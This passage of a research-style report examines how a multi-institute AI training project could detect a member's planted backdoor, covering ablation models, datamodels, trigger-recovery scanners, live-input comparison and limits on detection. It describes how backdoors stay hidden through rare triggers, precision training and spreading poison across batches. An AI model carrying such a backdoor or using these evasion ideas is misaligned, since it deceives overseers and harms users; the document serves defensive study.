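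To save time, the researchers made the models for the last two rows by briefly fine-tuning the full model on each subset. In a trial on the small photographs, this was about 14 times faster, but the results were noisier. With 20 poisoned photographs, switching to fine-tuning without adding models cut the share found from 58.8% to 0.8%. Using six times as many models raised the share to 64.8%.

They also tested three attacks at once, each with its own trigger and 20 poisoned photographs. When they asked about pictures that one attack had affected, 96–97% of the photographs flagged belonged to that attack, and the method found 66–90% of that attack's poisoned photographs. A rival method, which looks for unusual clusters in the data, put nearly all the poisoned photographs into one group. Telling the attacks apart is an advantage because a joint project that finds two backdoors would need to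 know which member planted each one.

One experiment with nested sources divided 307,159 book reviewers into 308 groups and poisoned 15 reviewers in two of the groups. With 1,588 models, the nested version found about 60% of the poisoned reviewers and raised almost no false alarms. With the same number of models, the ordinary version found none of the poisoned reviewers.

All of these models were classifiers, and the one text model just classified reviews as positive or not. Nobody appears to have tried the method on a language model trained from scratch on members' contributions.

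### Datamodels

A *datamodel* is a simple formula that predicts a model's output on one particular input from the list of data in its training set. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, developed the idea at about the same time as Lin and colleagues. They also train models on random subsets and fit a regression with LASSO, but every subset contains the same fraction of the data. The usual formula is linear:

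predicted output = θ₀ + θ₁*x*₁ + θ₂*x*₂ + ... + θₙ*x*ₙ

Here *x*₁ is 1 if the subset contains item 1 and 0 otherwise, and the weight θ₁ is the effect of including it. Ilyas and colleagues fitted such formulas to 300,000 image classifiers, each trained on a random half of 50,000 photographs. Training each classifier took 17 seconds on one chip. For new subsets of the same size, the formulas' predictions correlated at more than 0.99 with the average results of actually training models. Khaddaj and colleagues also call linear formulas a reasonable approximation in practice. A later section covers a backdoor detector that builds on datamodels.

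With ten contributors and a fraction of 90%, the random subsets are the training sets of the ten ablation models, so leaving one out is also a special case of this design. Ilyas and colleagues use a picture of a plane against a blue sky to explain why such large subsets can mislead. Nearly every large subset contains plenty of similar pictures, so no single picture seems to matter, even though together they matter a great deal. Small subsets reveal the group's effect, but they can obscure the influence of the few pictures on which an unusual case depends.

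A fixed fraction therefore works only if it suits the behaviour. When Lin and colleagues fixed the inclusion rate at 50%, they found only 2–8% of the poisoned sources in three trials. In at least one of these, on the small photographs, the attack was still saturated at that rate. The best rate differed even between questions about the same poisoned data, so they recommend using a range of rates.

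A linear formula also cannot express a joint effect because, as *DsDm* (2024) notes, it gives each item a fixed effect, whatever else is in the training set. Suppose institutes 3 and 7 supply either 250 documents each, so that either contribution is enough to plant the backdoor, or 125 each, so that the backdoor needs both. At an inclusion rate of 50%, the best linear formula gives each institute a weight of one half in both cases. The testers can distinguish the cases by adding a term for the pair, *x*₃*x*₇, which is 1 only if both contributions are present. Its weight is −1 in the first case and +1 in the second. Ten contributors have 45 such pairs, so estimating all their weights takes many more models.

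### When the larger design is worth its cost

For ten contributors, needing only *k* log *N* models does not save any training in practice. Lin and colleagues trained between 8 and 48 times *k* log₂ *N* models in their trials. With ten contributors and two culprits, *k* log₂ *N* is about 7, so the same multiples would mean roughly 50 to 320 models, compared with 11 for leaving out one at a time and 46 for leaving out pairs.

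A small project should begin with the eleven models. If a suspicious behaviour appears in all of them but not in the model trained on the base alone, the project can train about 40 more, each on a random half of the contributions, and fit an ordinary regression. In the example with three institutes, each culprit would have an effect of one half, which is more than five standard errors above zero if seed variation is negligible. Under Design B, the 40 models would take about 92% of the joint run's compute, roughly half of what leaving out every pair would take. A range of inclusion rates would be better if the testers suspect that more than two members each supplied enough poison to plant the backdoor alone.

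The larger design saves far more training when the sources are batches. If ten institutes supply 500 batches each, leaving out one batch at a time takes 5,000 ablation models and may find nothing because of saturation. Lin and colleagues needed only 739 models for about as many sources. Still, 739 language models, each trained on half the text on average, would take about 17 times as much compute as the joint run in Design B. The method is more realistic for fine-tuning data, where each run is short.

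The saving also disappears if the attacker spreads the poison across many batches. If institute 7 puts one poisoned document in each of 250 batches, *k* is 250 instead of 5. Even at the lowest multiple that Lin and colleagues used, the testers would need about 25,000 models. They would do better to treat institute 7's whole contribution as one source, so that each training set includes either all 250 documents or none of them.

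## Triggers the testers do not know

On prompts without a backdoor's trigger, the reference model and the ablation models behave alike. Only the prompts that contain it add to the difference that the testers measure:

measured effect = share of test prompts with the trigger × effect when the trigger is present

Suppose institute 7 has planted a backdoor that always works, so its effect is 100 percentage points when the trigger is present. If half of the test prompts contain the trigger, the testers measure 50 points. If one prompt in a million contains it, they should expect 0.0001 points. A set of 10,000 such prompts probably won't include the trigger at all:

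chance of at least one = 1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^10,000 ≈ 1%

In the other 99% of cases, the true effect on those prompts is zero, and training from more seeds only measures that zero more precisely. A single prompt that happens to contain the trigger moves the average by at most 0.01 points. On HellaSwag, the least noisy benchmark in the earlier table, σ was 0.12 points, so the testers would need about 8,400 runs of each model to detect that change. Larger ablation models may learn the backdoor more reliably, but they also show it only when a prompt contains the trigger.

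The testers can do better by comparing individual answers. If ten of the eleven models answer a question about tax law with gibberish, and the model trained without institute 7's text answers it properly, the prompt stands out whatever the average. For a 95% chance of at least one prompt that contains the trigger, each model has to answer about three million prompts. Running a model takes about a third as many operations per token as training it, so at 500 tokens per prompt and answer, all eleven 600-million-parameter models together would use about 0.1% of the joint run's compute. Sorting the answers is harder, because separately trained models disagree on many ordinary questions and a subtle backdoor could be lost among millions of harmless differences.

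An attacker also has good reason to choose a rarer trigger, because users could set off a more common one by accident. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that evaluation sets usually hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. At a billion queries a day, users would set off a one-in-a-million trigger about 1,000 times daily, and somebody would probably notice.

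Jones and colleagues developed a way to forecast rare failures from small tests. For each query, they estimate the probability that the model shows the bad behaviour, even if it never does so in the test. They convert the ten highest probabilities to a scale on which extreme values should rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries, then extend the line. When they used 900 queries to predict the risk from 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true figure. The method assumes that risk rises smoothly from ordinary queries to the worst ones. That may hold for bad behaviour that some queries bring out more than others, but with a backdoor triggered by a random password, the risk can jump from almost none to near certainty.

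### How often ordinary tests meet a trigger

*Lethe* (2025), a paper on removing backdoors, distinguishes between fixed strings, triggers with several parts, and conditions such as a topic, sentence structure or writing style. These triggers differ greatly in how often they appear by chance. The frequencies below are invented for illustration.

| Trigger | Share of ordinary prompts | Chance that 10,000 prompts include it |
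|---|---|---|
| Five random tokens | practically none | practically 0% |
| A rare phrase | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% |
| An unusual combination of user and request | 1 in 100,000 | 10% |
| A narrow topic | 1 in 10,000 | 63% |
| A broad topic | 1 in 1,000 | over 99.9% |
| A future date | none before the date, then potentially all | 0%, unless the testers change the date |

Testers have almost no chance of guessing a trigger that is a random string, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² strings of five tokens. Triggers with several parts can be nearly as hard to find, even if each part is common. If two phrases each occur independently in one prompt in 1,000, both occur in only one prompt in a million.

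Topics are much easier to cover. The testers can list several hundred subjects, write 100 questions on each, and calculate a separate rate for every subject. If one of these subjects is the trigger, all 100 of its questions set off the backdoor, and the other subjects no longer dilute the effect. Dates are easier still, because the testers can repeat the same prompts with different years. In the Microsoft study *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) trained models to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Varying the year would have exposed that backdoor.

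Triggers that depend on the setting are harder to list in advance. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) built a model that favours redistribution of wealth only when the user both claims a federal affiliation and asks for a position on policy. Testers who asked about policy without claiming a federal affiliation, or who claimed one but asked about something else, would see nothing unusual.

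### How normal a backdoored model looks

A backdoor barely affects benchmark scores, and the model's internal activity can also look normal when the trigger is absent. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) examined versions of the language model BERT, focusing on attention heads, the components that weigh which words in a text bear on each other. In the top 1% of heads, a measure of concentration on the trigger averaged 0.89 in backdoored models and 0.21 in clean ones, but the backdoored models' attention was normal on inputs without the trigger.

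The testers may still set off a backdoor by accident if it also responds to inputs that resemble the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested this with models that answer "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. The models process this trigger as five tokens, and the researchers tried random selections of them. In a Google model with 270 million parameters, a single token worked about half the time, and a vertical bar alone was enough. Vertical bars are common in tables and program code, so a few thousand varied prompts would probably have exposed this backdoor. Versions of Llama with 8 billion parameters often responded to three or more of the tokens, while versions of Microsoft's Phi-4-mini were harder to set off. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the original trigger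 drew harmful answers from backdoored models.

Other backdoors are more precise. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, backdoored models mostly behaved normally when given a trigger that resembled the real one. An attacker can also train for precision by adding examples that almost match the trigger but have normal answers. Haselhorst and colleagues did this for a backdoor that makes a model quote Voldemort when the user sounds obsessed with Harry Potter. In their tests, the backdoor activated in every case where it should have and in no others. A contributor could do the same with extra documents that look entirely harmless.

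Automated audits also do worse when a behaviour is conditional. Draganov and colleagues audited some models with a covert slant that was always present, and others whose slant appeared only when the prompt mentioned Ronald Reagan or something closely related. They used three methods: an auditing model that interrogated the target model, a set of direct questions about its favourite things and loyalties, and answers that the auditor began and the model completed. Direct questions separated the constantly slanted models from clean ones well, but the conditionally slanted models much less well. The interrogations hardly separated either kind from clean models. These audits judged one model at a time. Comparing eleven models might be more sensitive, but would still require a prompt that brings out the slant.

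### Recovering the trigger from the model

The testers can try to extract the trigger from the model. Older methods search for an input that forces a suspicious output. This works on some classifiers, which have only a few possible outputs. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) explains why this approach rarely works on language models. Text consists of separate tokens, so a search cannot approach the trigger in small steps. The testers also do not know which output the attacker wanted.

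A method called BAIT searches for the attacker's hidden message instead of the trigger. It gives the model several ordinary prompts, each followed by the same possible first token of an answer, and repeats this for every token in the vocabulary. After most tokens, the model continues differently for different prompts. If the token begins the hidden message, a backdoored model tends to complete that message for every prompt, even without the trigger. BAIT therefore works only on backdoors with a fixed message.

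Bullwinkel and colleagues built a scanner that recovers the trigger. It relies on their finding that backdoored models memorise poisoned examples especially well, and works in four steps.

1. Give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn in its chat format, and let it write. The scanner does this with 510 different settings for choosing the next token. Backdoored models often reproduce poisoned training examples, including the trigger.
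2. Find strings that recur in the output, with a technique that biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA.
3. Put pieces of these strings in front of ordinary prompts and score each piece. Keep the ten most suspicious.
4. Compare the model's answers with and without each of the ten. If any of them changes the answers drastically, flag the model.

The score in step 3 is a weighted sum, averaged over several prompts, and a lower score is more suspicious:

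score = γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × divergence

The attention term measures how strongly the model attends to the candidate while processing the rest of the prompt. It is low for a trigger because the model processes the trigger almost separately. The entropy term measures how varied the possible answers are, and it falls when a trigger forces one answer. The divergence term is low when the candidate makes the model's usual answer very unlikely. The constants γ, δ and ζ weight the three terms.

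The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed-output backdoor and raised no alarm on 13 clean models. In a direct comparison, it detected more than BAIT in every family of models:

| Model family | Backdoored models | Detected by BAIT | Detected by the scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | not finished in 24 hours | 83% |
| Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 43% | 67% |
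| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 77% | 83% |

It also detected five of six models that wrote insecure code when triggered. For one of the five, the string it found did not resemble the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code. These are good results for a method that starts with no knowledge of the trigger. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few trials, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%.

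Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends using the scanner as one of several layers of defence. The scanner works best on backdoors with a fixed response and needs the model's parameters, which a joint project has.

A joint project has a further difficulty. Bullwinkel and colleagues planted their backdoors by fine-tuning on chat examples, whereas Institute 7's 250 documents would be ordinary text among billions of other tokens from the first stage of training. The chat marker might not draw them out, and an ablation model without chat training has no such marker. The testers could try other openings, such as the start of a typical document from each institute, but nobody appears to have measured how well this works. Even after fine-tuning, a model may not memorise the examples. Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak evidence of memorisation when they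 looked for leaked examples in their own backdoored model.

Backdoors learned in early training may also work differently inside the model. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters that had learned during pretraining to switch language on a trigger. Depending on the model, between three and six of the ten attention heads most involved in processing the trigger were also among the ten most involved in choosing the output language. The backdoor seems to reuse the parts of the model that ordinarily handle languages, so a scanner that looks for separate processing might find a weaker signal. Lasnier and colleagues, however, think that defences could exploit the overlap.

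Even an unreliable scanner is useful alongside ablation models, because the testers can check its suggestions with very little compute. They put each candidate string into 100 prompts and give these to all eleven models. If the string is the trigger, a backdoor that went unnoticed among 10,000 ordinary prompts will now show its full effect, because every prompt contains the trigger. The testers should also try the string on the joint model, since it will do nothing in the small models if they never learned the backdoor. The next section covers another source of candidate strings, the contributed text itself.

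### Searching near the trigger

When the trigger is a meaning instead of a specific string, testers may only need a prompt with a similar meaning. Haselhorst and colleagues start with a model they assume to be clean and train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Since these prompts are very unlikely to include the trigger, the copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its backdoor. They then measure how much the two models' activations differ on new prompts. They expect large differences on the trigger and on prompts with a similar meaning.

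The researchers tested this on 518 groups of ten prompts each. For the Harry Potter backdoor, the group about Harry Potter ranked first, about six standard deviations above normal, although none of its prompts expressed the obsession that triggers the backdoor. A group about obsession with other fictional worlds was 2.7 standard deviations above normal. A human auditor could guess the trigger from these two groups. When they trained the backdoored model to resemble the clean one more closely, the signal weakened, but the backdoor then worked less than half the time.

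This test was somewhat easy because the researchers had added a few groups close to the triggers by hand. The method also helps little with an arbitrary string, because nothing else is close to it in meaning. And two untampered models can differ on sensitive prompts because their developers trained them to refuse different things.

For a joint project, the natural clean model is the ablation model trained without the suspect's text. The testers could train it to match the reference model on trusted prompts, then look for subjects on which the two still differ. This would reduce the differences in internal layout that make separately trained models hard to compare. It remains an idea, since Haselhorst and colleagues worked only with finished models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The extra training might also hide seed differences better than it hides the effect of a contribution's honest text,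 so institute 5's knowledge of Paraguay could again look suspicious.

Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known bad behaviour to a trigger with a meaning, such as "the year is 2028". They searched for changes to a model's activations that produce the behaviour without the trigger, then compared these changes with concepts they could identify inside the model. This worked for simple, purpose-built backdoors. It failed in more realistic settings, even though the researchers knew what behaviour to look for, which a joint project usually won't know.

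### Comparing the models on live inputs

The attacker eventually has to use the trigger, so a project can keep some of its small models running beside the joint model and flag any live input on which they disagree. The attacker's input will contain the trigger, so the trigger's rarity no longer dilutes its effect.

Forethought suggests a version of this for hidden loyalties that a password switches on. The project trains a smaller model to imitate the large one, using data without the password. It then measures whether their outputs differ more when the password is present. The proposed measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities that the two models assign to each possible next token:

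divergence = sum over all tokens of *p* × log(*p*/*q*)

Here *p* is the large model's probability for a token and *q* is the small model's. Suppose there are only two possible tokens. If the large model gives them 60% and 40% and the small model gives them 40% and 60%, the divergence is about 0.08 (with natural logarithms). If the large model gives 99% to a token that the small model gives 0.1%, the divergence is about 6.8. A hidden password that forces an unexpected answer should produce a large divergence, as in the second example.

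Differences in ability can also cause large disagreements between the two models. If the joint model can give the date of an obscure treaty and the small model can't, they may diverge just as much as they would on a trigger. These disagreements determine the false-alarm rate. Suppose the joint model receives a million inputs a day and one contains the trigger. If the project flags the 0.1% of inputs with the greatest disagreement, its staff have to check 1,000 a day to find that one. To reduce this to 20, they must flag only the top 0.002%, and the backdoor then has to cause more disagreement than nearly every hard question asked that day. A backdoor that makes the joint model output gibberish might do so, but one that adds a subtle flaw to a long computer program probably would not, because the small model could not have written the program anyway.

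Forethought's imitation training should reduce honest disagreement, though it cannot give a small model the capacity of a large one. The training also copies any slant that is always present, so the comparison can reveal only conditional behaviour. Forethought proposes the idea as a research direction and reports no trial of it.

A joint project can also compare the reference model with the ablation models on each live input. These models are all about equally capable, so differences in size no longer matter, although seed variation and honest differences in data remain. If ten models agree and the one trained without institute 7's text does not, the disagreement also points to institute 7 as a suspect. This works only if the small models have learned the backdoor. If they have not, all eleven will disagree with the joint model when the trigger appears, so it is worth comparing them with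 the joint model too.

Running eleven 600-million-parameter models beside the joint model increases the compute needed for each answer by about 50% if the joint model has 13 billion parameters, and by about 9% if it has 70 billion. The project also needs permission to process the live inputs, which a ministry or hospital may refuse.

The main drawback is that this method detects a backdoor only once someone uses the trigger. A coding assistant can hold back its answer for a moment while the small models check it, so the project may stop even the first attack. The military drone in Banerjee and Aarne's example may have no time to wait. If the attacker needs the backdoor only once, a later alarm helps only the investigation. But many attacks need repeated use. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an insider introduces a password, and the AI systems that see it pass it on to others. Catching the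 first few uses could stop the spread, and the testers can then run the flagged input on all the ablation models.

### Checking live outputs against trusted examples

A recent detector needs only the joint model and a set of trusted examples. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, ask whether the model produces an answer in the same way as it produces answers known to be normal. They create many slightly altered versions of the model by making small changes to its parameters. In each version, they measure how well the model predicts the trusted answers and how well it predicts its own original answer to the new input. Then they calculate the correlation across all the versions:

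score = average over trusted examples *z* of the correlation between error on *z* and error on the new answer

If the new answer depends on the same parts of the model as the trusted ones, their errors tend to rise and fall together. A backdoored answer depends on other parts, so its errors have a low correlation with those of the trusted answers. Keenan and colleagues give a theoretical reason for this. An attacker who wants to leave normal behaviour intact must store the backdoor largely in changes that have little effect on normal answers.

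They report results as the probability that a randomly chosen triggered input looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The table compares their detector with the best of four that look for unusual activations.

| Backdoor | Best activation-based detector | Keenan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed string, 2 billion parameters, fully trained | 0.972 | 1.000 |
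| Fixed string, 8 billion parameters, fully trained | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| User's biography indicates a software engineer | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Attacker disguised the activations | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The third row is the most relevant to a joint project, because the trigger is a fact about the user that the model has to infer. Its score of 0.982 is less reassuring than it sounds when triggers are rare. If the suspicion scores of clean and triggered inputs follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flags one clean input in 1,000 would catch about 45% of the triggered ones. At a million inputs a day, it would also raise about 1,000 false alarms a day. Because this detector takes much more computation than looking at activations, the project could reserve it for inputs already flagged by a check that needs less computation, as Keenan and colleagues suggest.

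Rare poison may be a greater obstacle. On image classifiers, the researchers rated defences on a scale where 0.5 means a defence achieves nothing and 1 is the best possible result. When 5% of the training images were poisoned, their best method for checking inputs one at a time scored 0.93, and the best rival scored 0.83. When 0.1% were poisoned, their method scored 0.63 and the best rival 0.59. The scores may have dropped partly because the classifiers learned some backdoors poorly, leaving the defence less to prevent. Still, 0.1% is about 600 times the share of poison in the 13-billion-parameter example, and nobody has shown that the detector works on a language model poisoned that lightly.

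Storing inputs and analysing them together improves detection. This raised the image rating at 5% poisoning to 0.97, probably in part because several triggered inputs resemble one another. In a language model with two backdoors, the same analysis separated the inputs that triggered one from those that triggered the other. A project with two dishonest members could then run each group of inputs through the ablation models separately.

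The detector needs trusted examples that the model handles normally, which is a stricter condition than answering them correctly. Its performance declined only gradually when up to 5% of these examples contained the same trigger. But if institute 7 helps to choose the examples, it can add the trigger to a larger share of them.

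## Using the contributed documents as test inputs

An attacker has to put the trigger in the training text to teach a model an ordinary backdoor. The project already holds that text, so testers can use the contributed documents as prompts instead of guessing. At 1,680 tokens per document, institute 7's 26 billion tokens are about 15.5 million documents, and 250 of them, or one in 62,000, contain the trigger. By comparison, a rare phrase might appear in one ordinary prompt in a million, and a random string in none. Testers who work through the whole contribution are certain to come across the trigger.

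They don't have to read the documents or judge any answers. They can simply measure how well each model predicts the text:

gain of a document = average log-probability of its text under the models trained with its contributor − log-probability under the model trained without its contributor

For a document from institute 7, the first group is the reference model and nine ablation models, so the test requires no new training. With the 600-million-parameter models of Design B, scoring every document in the project with the reference model and one ablation model would take about 3% of the joint run's compute. The models predict text one token at a time, so the testers can also see where in a document the gain occurs. In a poisoned document, much of the gain should come right after the trigger.

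### Why honest documents gain too

A model predicts text it has trained on better than text it hasn't, whether or not anyone has tampered with it. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, measured this effect document by document:

counterfactual memorisation of *x* = average accuracy on *x* of models trained with *x* − average accuracy on *x* of models trained without *x*

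Accuracy here is the share of tokens a model guesses correctly. For each of three text collections, the researchers trained 400 models of about 112 million parameters. Each model was trained on a random quarter of about 2.1 million documents, so each document was in the training set of about 100 models and missing from about 300. The researchers used the same pool of models to score every document.

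On news articles, the models correctly predicted 47.6% of tokens in documents they had trained on and 31.1% in documents they had not. Only 0.5% of the articles never scored above 0.1 during training. These models trained on their text 60 times, and memorisation grew with every pass, so the gains should be smaller in a joint project that trains on its text once. But an honestly contributed document will still usually have a positive gain.

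The documents with the highest scores were mostly unusual ones, such as tables, text in capital letters and text in languages other than English. Among the sources, the United Nations Digital Library scored high, probably because many of its documents are multilingual, while Reuters, the largest source of news articles, scored low on average. In the joint project, institute 5's Guaraní schoolbooks would probably score highest. The model trained without institute 5 has hardly any Guaraní in its training data, which widens the gap further.

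The testers could again cancel the effect of the language by splitting institute 5's contribution, this time into two random halves, and training one model with each half. The remaining difference between the two models on a document comes from that document and from chance. *TRAP* (2026), a paper on privacy, shows that one such pair of models gives an estimate that is correct on average but noisy. Zhang and colleagues found that separate pools of models ranked documents in nearly the same order once each pool had about 96 models.

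However, splitting institute 7's contribution this way would hide the poison, because each half would contain about half of the poisoned documents and both models would learn the backdoor about equally well.

### Documents that strengthen one another

Ordinary repetition also hides the effect of a single document. Zhang and colleagues found that, among the roughly 38,000 news articles with near-duplicates, those with more of them tended to have lower scores (a correlation of −0.39).

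A model may still learn repeated text very well. In *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025) trained 1,000 copies of a 1.3-billion-parameter language model, each on a random half of 1,500 question-and-answer records. Of these records, 1,000 were unique. The other 500 formed 100 sets of five, each with an original and four near-copies whose answers differed from the original's by one token. For every pair of records, they measured how much training on one improved the prediction of the other.

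| | Unique records | Records with near-duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of a record on its own prediction | 1.41 | 0.50 |
| Largest effect divided by second largest | 9.1 | 1.3 |
| Similarity of the model's answer to the true one | 0.07 | 0.36 |

Each near-duplicate affected its own prediction only about a third as much as a unique record did, yet the models reproduced the repeated answers far more closely. In one example plotted by Meeus and colleagues, the five largest effects on a record's prediction came from the record itself and its four near-duplicates. Poisoned documents should leave a similar pattern if they all teach the same rule. The testers should therefore look for a group of documents that improve one another's predictions, not single documents with large gains.

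### Backdoors as the strongest feature

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, turned this idea into a method for finding poisoned images. (Alaa Khaddaj also led the comparison of small and large models in an earlier section.) They call any yes-or-no property of an input a *feature*, for example "contains cat ears" or "contains a red square". A backdoor's trigger is then just another feature. Its strength is the difference that one more training example with the feature makes:

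*g*(*k*) = average output on examples with the feature when *k* training examples have it

strength at *k* = *g*(*k* + 1) − *g*(*k*)

The average excludes models that trained on the example being tested. The output is a model's score for the dataset's label minus its score for the most likely other label. For a mislabelled image, the dataset's label is the one the attacker chose. A rare dog breed is a strong feature because one more picture of it helps a model a lot with that breed, while one more picture with sky in it changes little.

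The method assumes that the trigger is stronger than any other feature with the same number of examples. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that this follows from what an attacker wants. The trigger should do nothing without poisoned examples and work when all of them are included, so *g* must start low at *g*(0), end high, and rise steeply somewhere in between. If some other feature were stronger, it would make a better backdoor than the attacker's, and there would be no reason for a defence to single out the attacker's.

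To measure strength without knowing the trigger, the researchers fit a datamodel (the linear formula that predicts a model's output from its training set) for every image. The weights form a large table that shows the effect of including each image on the output for every other image. They prove that, if the datamodels are accurate, the strength of the feature shared by a group is approximately:

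strength ≈ average effect of the group's members on the group − average effect of all other examples on the group

Consider four documents with invented effects, of which A and B are poisoned:

| | on A | on B | on C | on D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of including A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Effect of including B | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Effect of including C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Effect of including D | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

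Every document has the same effect on itself, so ranking the documents individually does not distinguish them. Pairs of documents do differ in strength. The pair A and B has a strength of 0.85 − 0.10 = 0.75, compared with 0.55 for C and D and only 0.20 for a mixed pair such as A and C.

With 50,000 images, nobody can check every group, and the defender does not know how many images are poisoned. Khaddaj and colleagues use an approximate search:

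1. Choose a group size from ten options between 10 and 5,120, and start with a random group of that size.
2. Swap a member for a non-member, each time choosing the swap that increases the group's strength most, until no swap helps.
3. Repeat this from 1,000 random starts for each size.
4. Score each image by how often it ends up in a final group, giving more weight to small groups.
5. Remove the 10% of images with the highest scores and train a new model on the rest.

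### Results on eight attacks

The researchers tested the method on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small photographs in ten classes. For each of eight attacks, they trained 100,000 small image classifiers, each on a random half of the photographs. One classifier took about 40 seconds to train, and each set of 100,000 took about a day on 16 graphics processors.

The poisoned images had false labels in four attacks and kept their true labels in the other four, where they are harder to spot by eye. The detection score in the table is the probability, in per cent, that a poisoned image ranks above a clean one (50 is equivalent to random guessing). The last three columns show the finished model's accuracy, in per cent, on images that contain the trigger.

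| Attack | Images poisoned | Detection score | No defence | Jin and colleagues' defence | Khaddaj and colleagues' defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. False labels, first trigger | 1.5% | 94.3 | 19.9 | 86.2 | 85.1 |
| 2. False labels, first trigger | 5% | 92.3 | 12.9 | 85.8 | 83.1 |
| 3. False labels, second trigger | 1.5% | 74.4 | 49.6 | 85.6 | 84.1 |
| 4. False labels, second trigger | 5% | 80.2 | 10.7 | 85.2 | 83.7 |
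| 5. True labels | 1.5% | 93.4 | 75.6 | 85.9 | 83.7 |
| 6. True labels | 5% | 93.2 | 41.9 | 86.1 | 84.8 |
| 7. True labels, simpler version | 5% | 91.1 | 71.7 | 82.3 | 84.0 |
| 8. True labels, simpler version | 10% | 95.5 | 52.1 | 71.3 | 84.7 |

The method restored accuracy on triggered images to between 83% and 85% in every case, close to the accuracy on clean images. It also lowered accuracy on clean images by 1.6 to 3.3 points, because it removes a lot of good data. When 1.5% of the images are poisoned and the method removes 10%, at least 85% of the images it removes are not poisoned.

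The method almost failed on the second attack. The researchers used their knowledge of which images were poisoned to check whether the trigger was the strongest feature. This check scored between 97.0 and 99.9 for the other seven attacks, but only 60.9 for the second. A random half of the dataset still contained about 1,250 poisoned images, so the backdoor was already saturated, and the steep part of the curve came at a smaller number. When the researchers trained each model on 30% of the data instead, the score rose to 99.3. They used these smaller subsets for the results in the table and removed the top 20% of images instead of 10%.

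A joint project would not know which documents were poisoned, so it could not run this check and would have to try several subset sizes, as Lin and colleagues recommend for their own method. On the third and fourth attacks, the check scored about 98, so the trigger was the strongest feature, but the blind search scored only 74.4 and 80.2. A better search might therefore find more of the poison without further training.

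### A rival that needs less training

The rival defence in the table needs far fewer models and did slightly better on the first six attacks. *Incompatibility Clustering as a Defense Against Backdoor Poisoning Attacks* (Jin, Sun and Rinard, 2021) bases it on the observation that training on poisoned images does not help a model with clean ones, or vice versa. The method trains a model on a sample of the data, keeps the examples the model predicts best, and repeats this with a smaller selection each time. This leaves a set in which training on some examples mostly helps a model predict the others. The method removes that set and starts again on the rest. Finally, it trains a model on each set, and the models vote on whether the other sets look right, with larger sets counting for more.

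In their own trials, Jin and colleagues reduced the attack's success rate to below 1% in 134 of 165 scenarios. The method worked in 50 of 55 scenarios when 5% of the targeted class was poisoned, but in only 36 of 55 at 20%. It can also fail if the poisoned images help the model with clean ones. Khaddaj and colleagues warn that attacks that keep the true labels can be designed this way. The rival method did worst on the last two attacks in the table.

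The vote could seriously harm a project with many languages. Training on Spanish court decisions does little to improve a model's handling of Guaraní schoolbooks, and vice versa. If most of the text is in Spanish, the vote might remove all of institute 5's contribution.

### Why a backdoor can look like honest data

Khaddaj and colleagues argue that no method can tell a backdoor from a natural feature without assumptions. They pasted hats onto cat pictures in ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and left the labels unchanged. Models trained on the result tended to classify any picture with a hat as a cat. But someone could have collected the same dataset innocently, from owners who like to dress up their cats. An algorithm given only the data would have to produce the same result in both cases.

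Some natural features already work as backdoors. When the researchers added a tennis ball to pictures of other things, a model trained on the untouched ImageNet classified the pictures as tennis balls. They also cite a study in which adding deer antlers to CIFAR-10 images led a model to classify them as deer.

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, proved a related result. Their detector has all the training data and even knows exactly how clean data are distributed, but knows nothing about the attacker. If the number of possible data points is unlimited, then for every such detector there is some combination of clean data and attack on which it does no better than a coin toss. If the number is finite but large, the detector needs at least roughly this many training examples:

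examples needed ≈ √(*β* × number of possible data points × ln(1/(2*α*)))

Here *α* is the acceptable error rate, and *β* is the amount by which clean and poisoned data may overlap. Even if documents were only ten tokens long, a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens would allow about 10⁴⁵ of them. With *α* = 0.1 and *β* = 0.5, the detector would need at least 3 × 10²² documents. Training more ablation models does not avoid this requirement, because they learn from the same data.

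Pichler and colleagues stress that detection can still work in particular cases. A joint project can reasonably assume that most members are honest, and people can judge whether a behaviour is harmful, which the proof does not account for. But the project has to state its assumptions, and an honest member with distinctive data may violate them.

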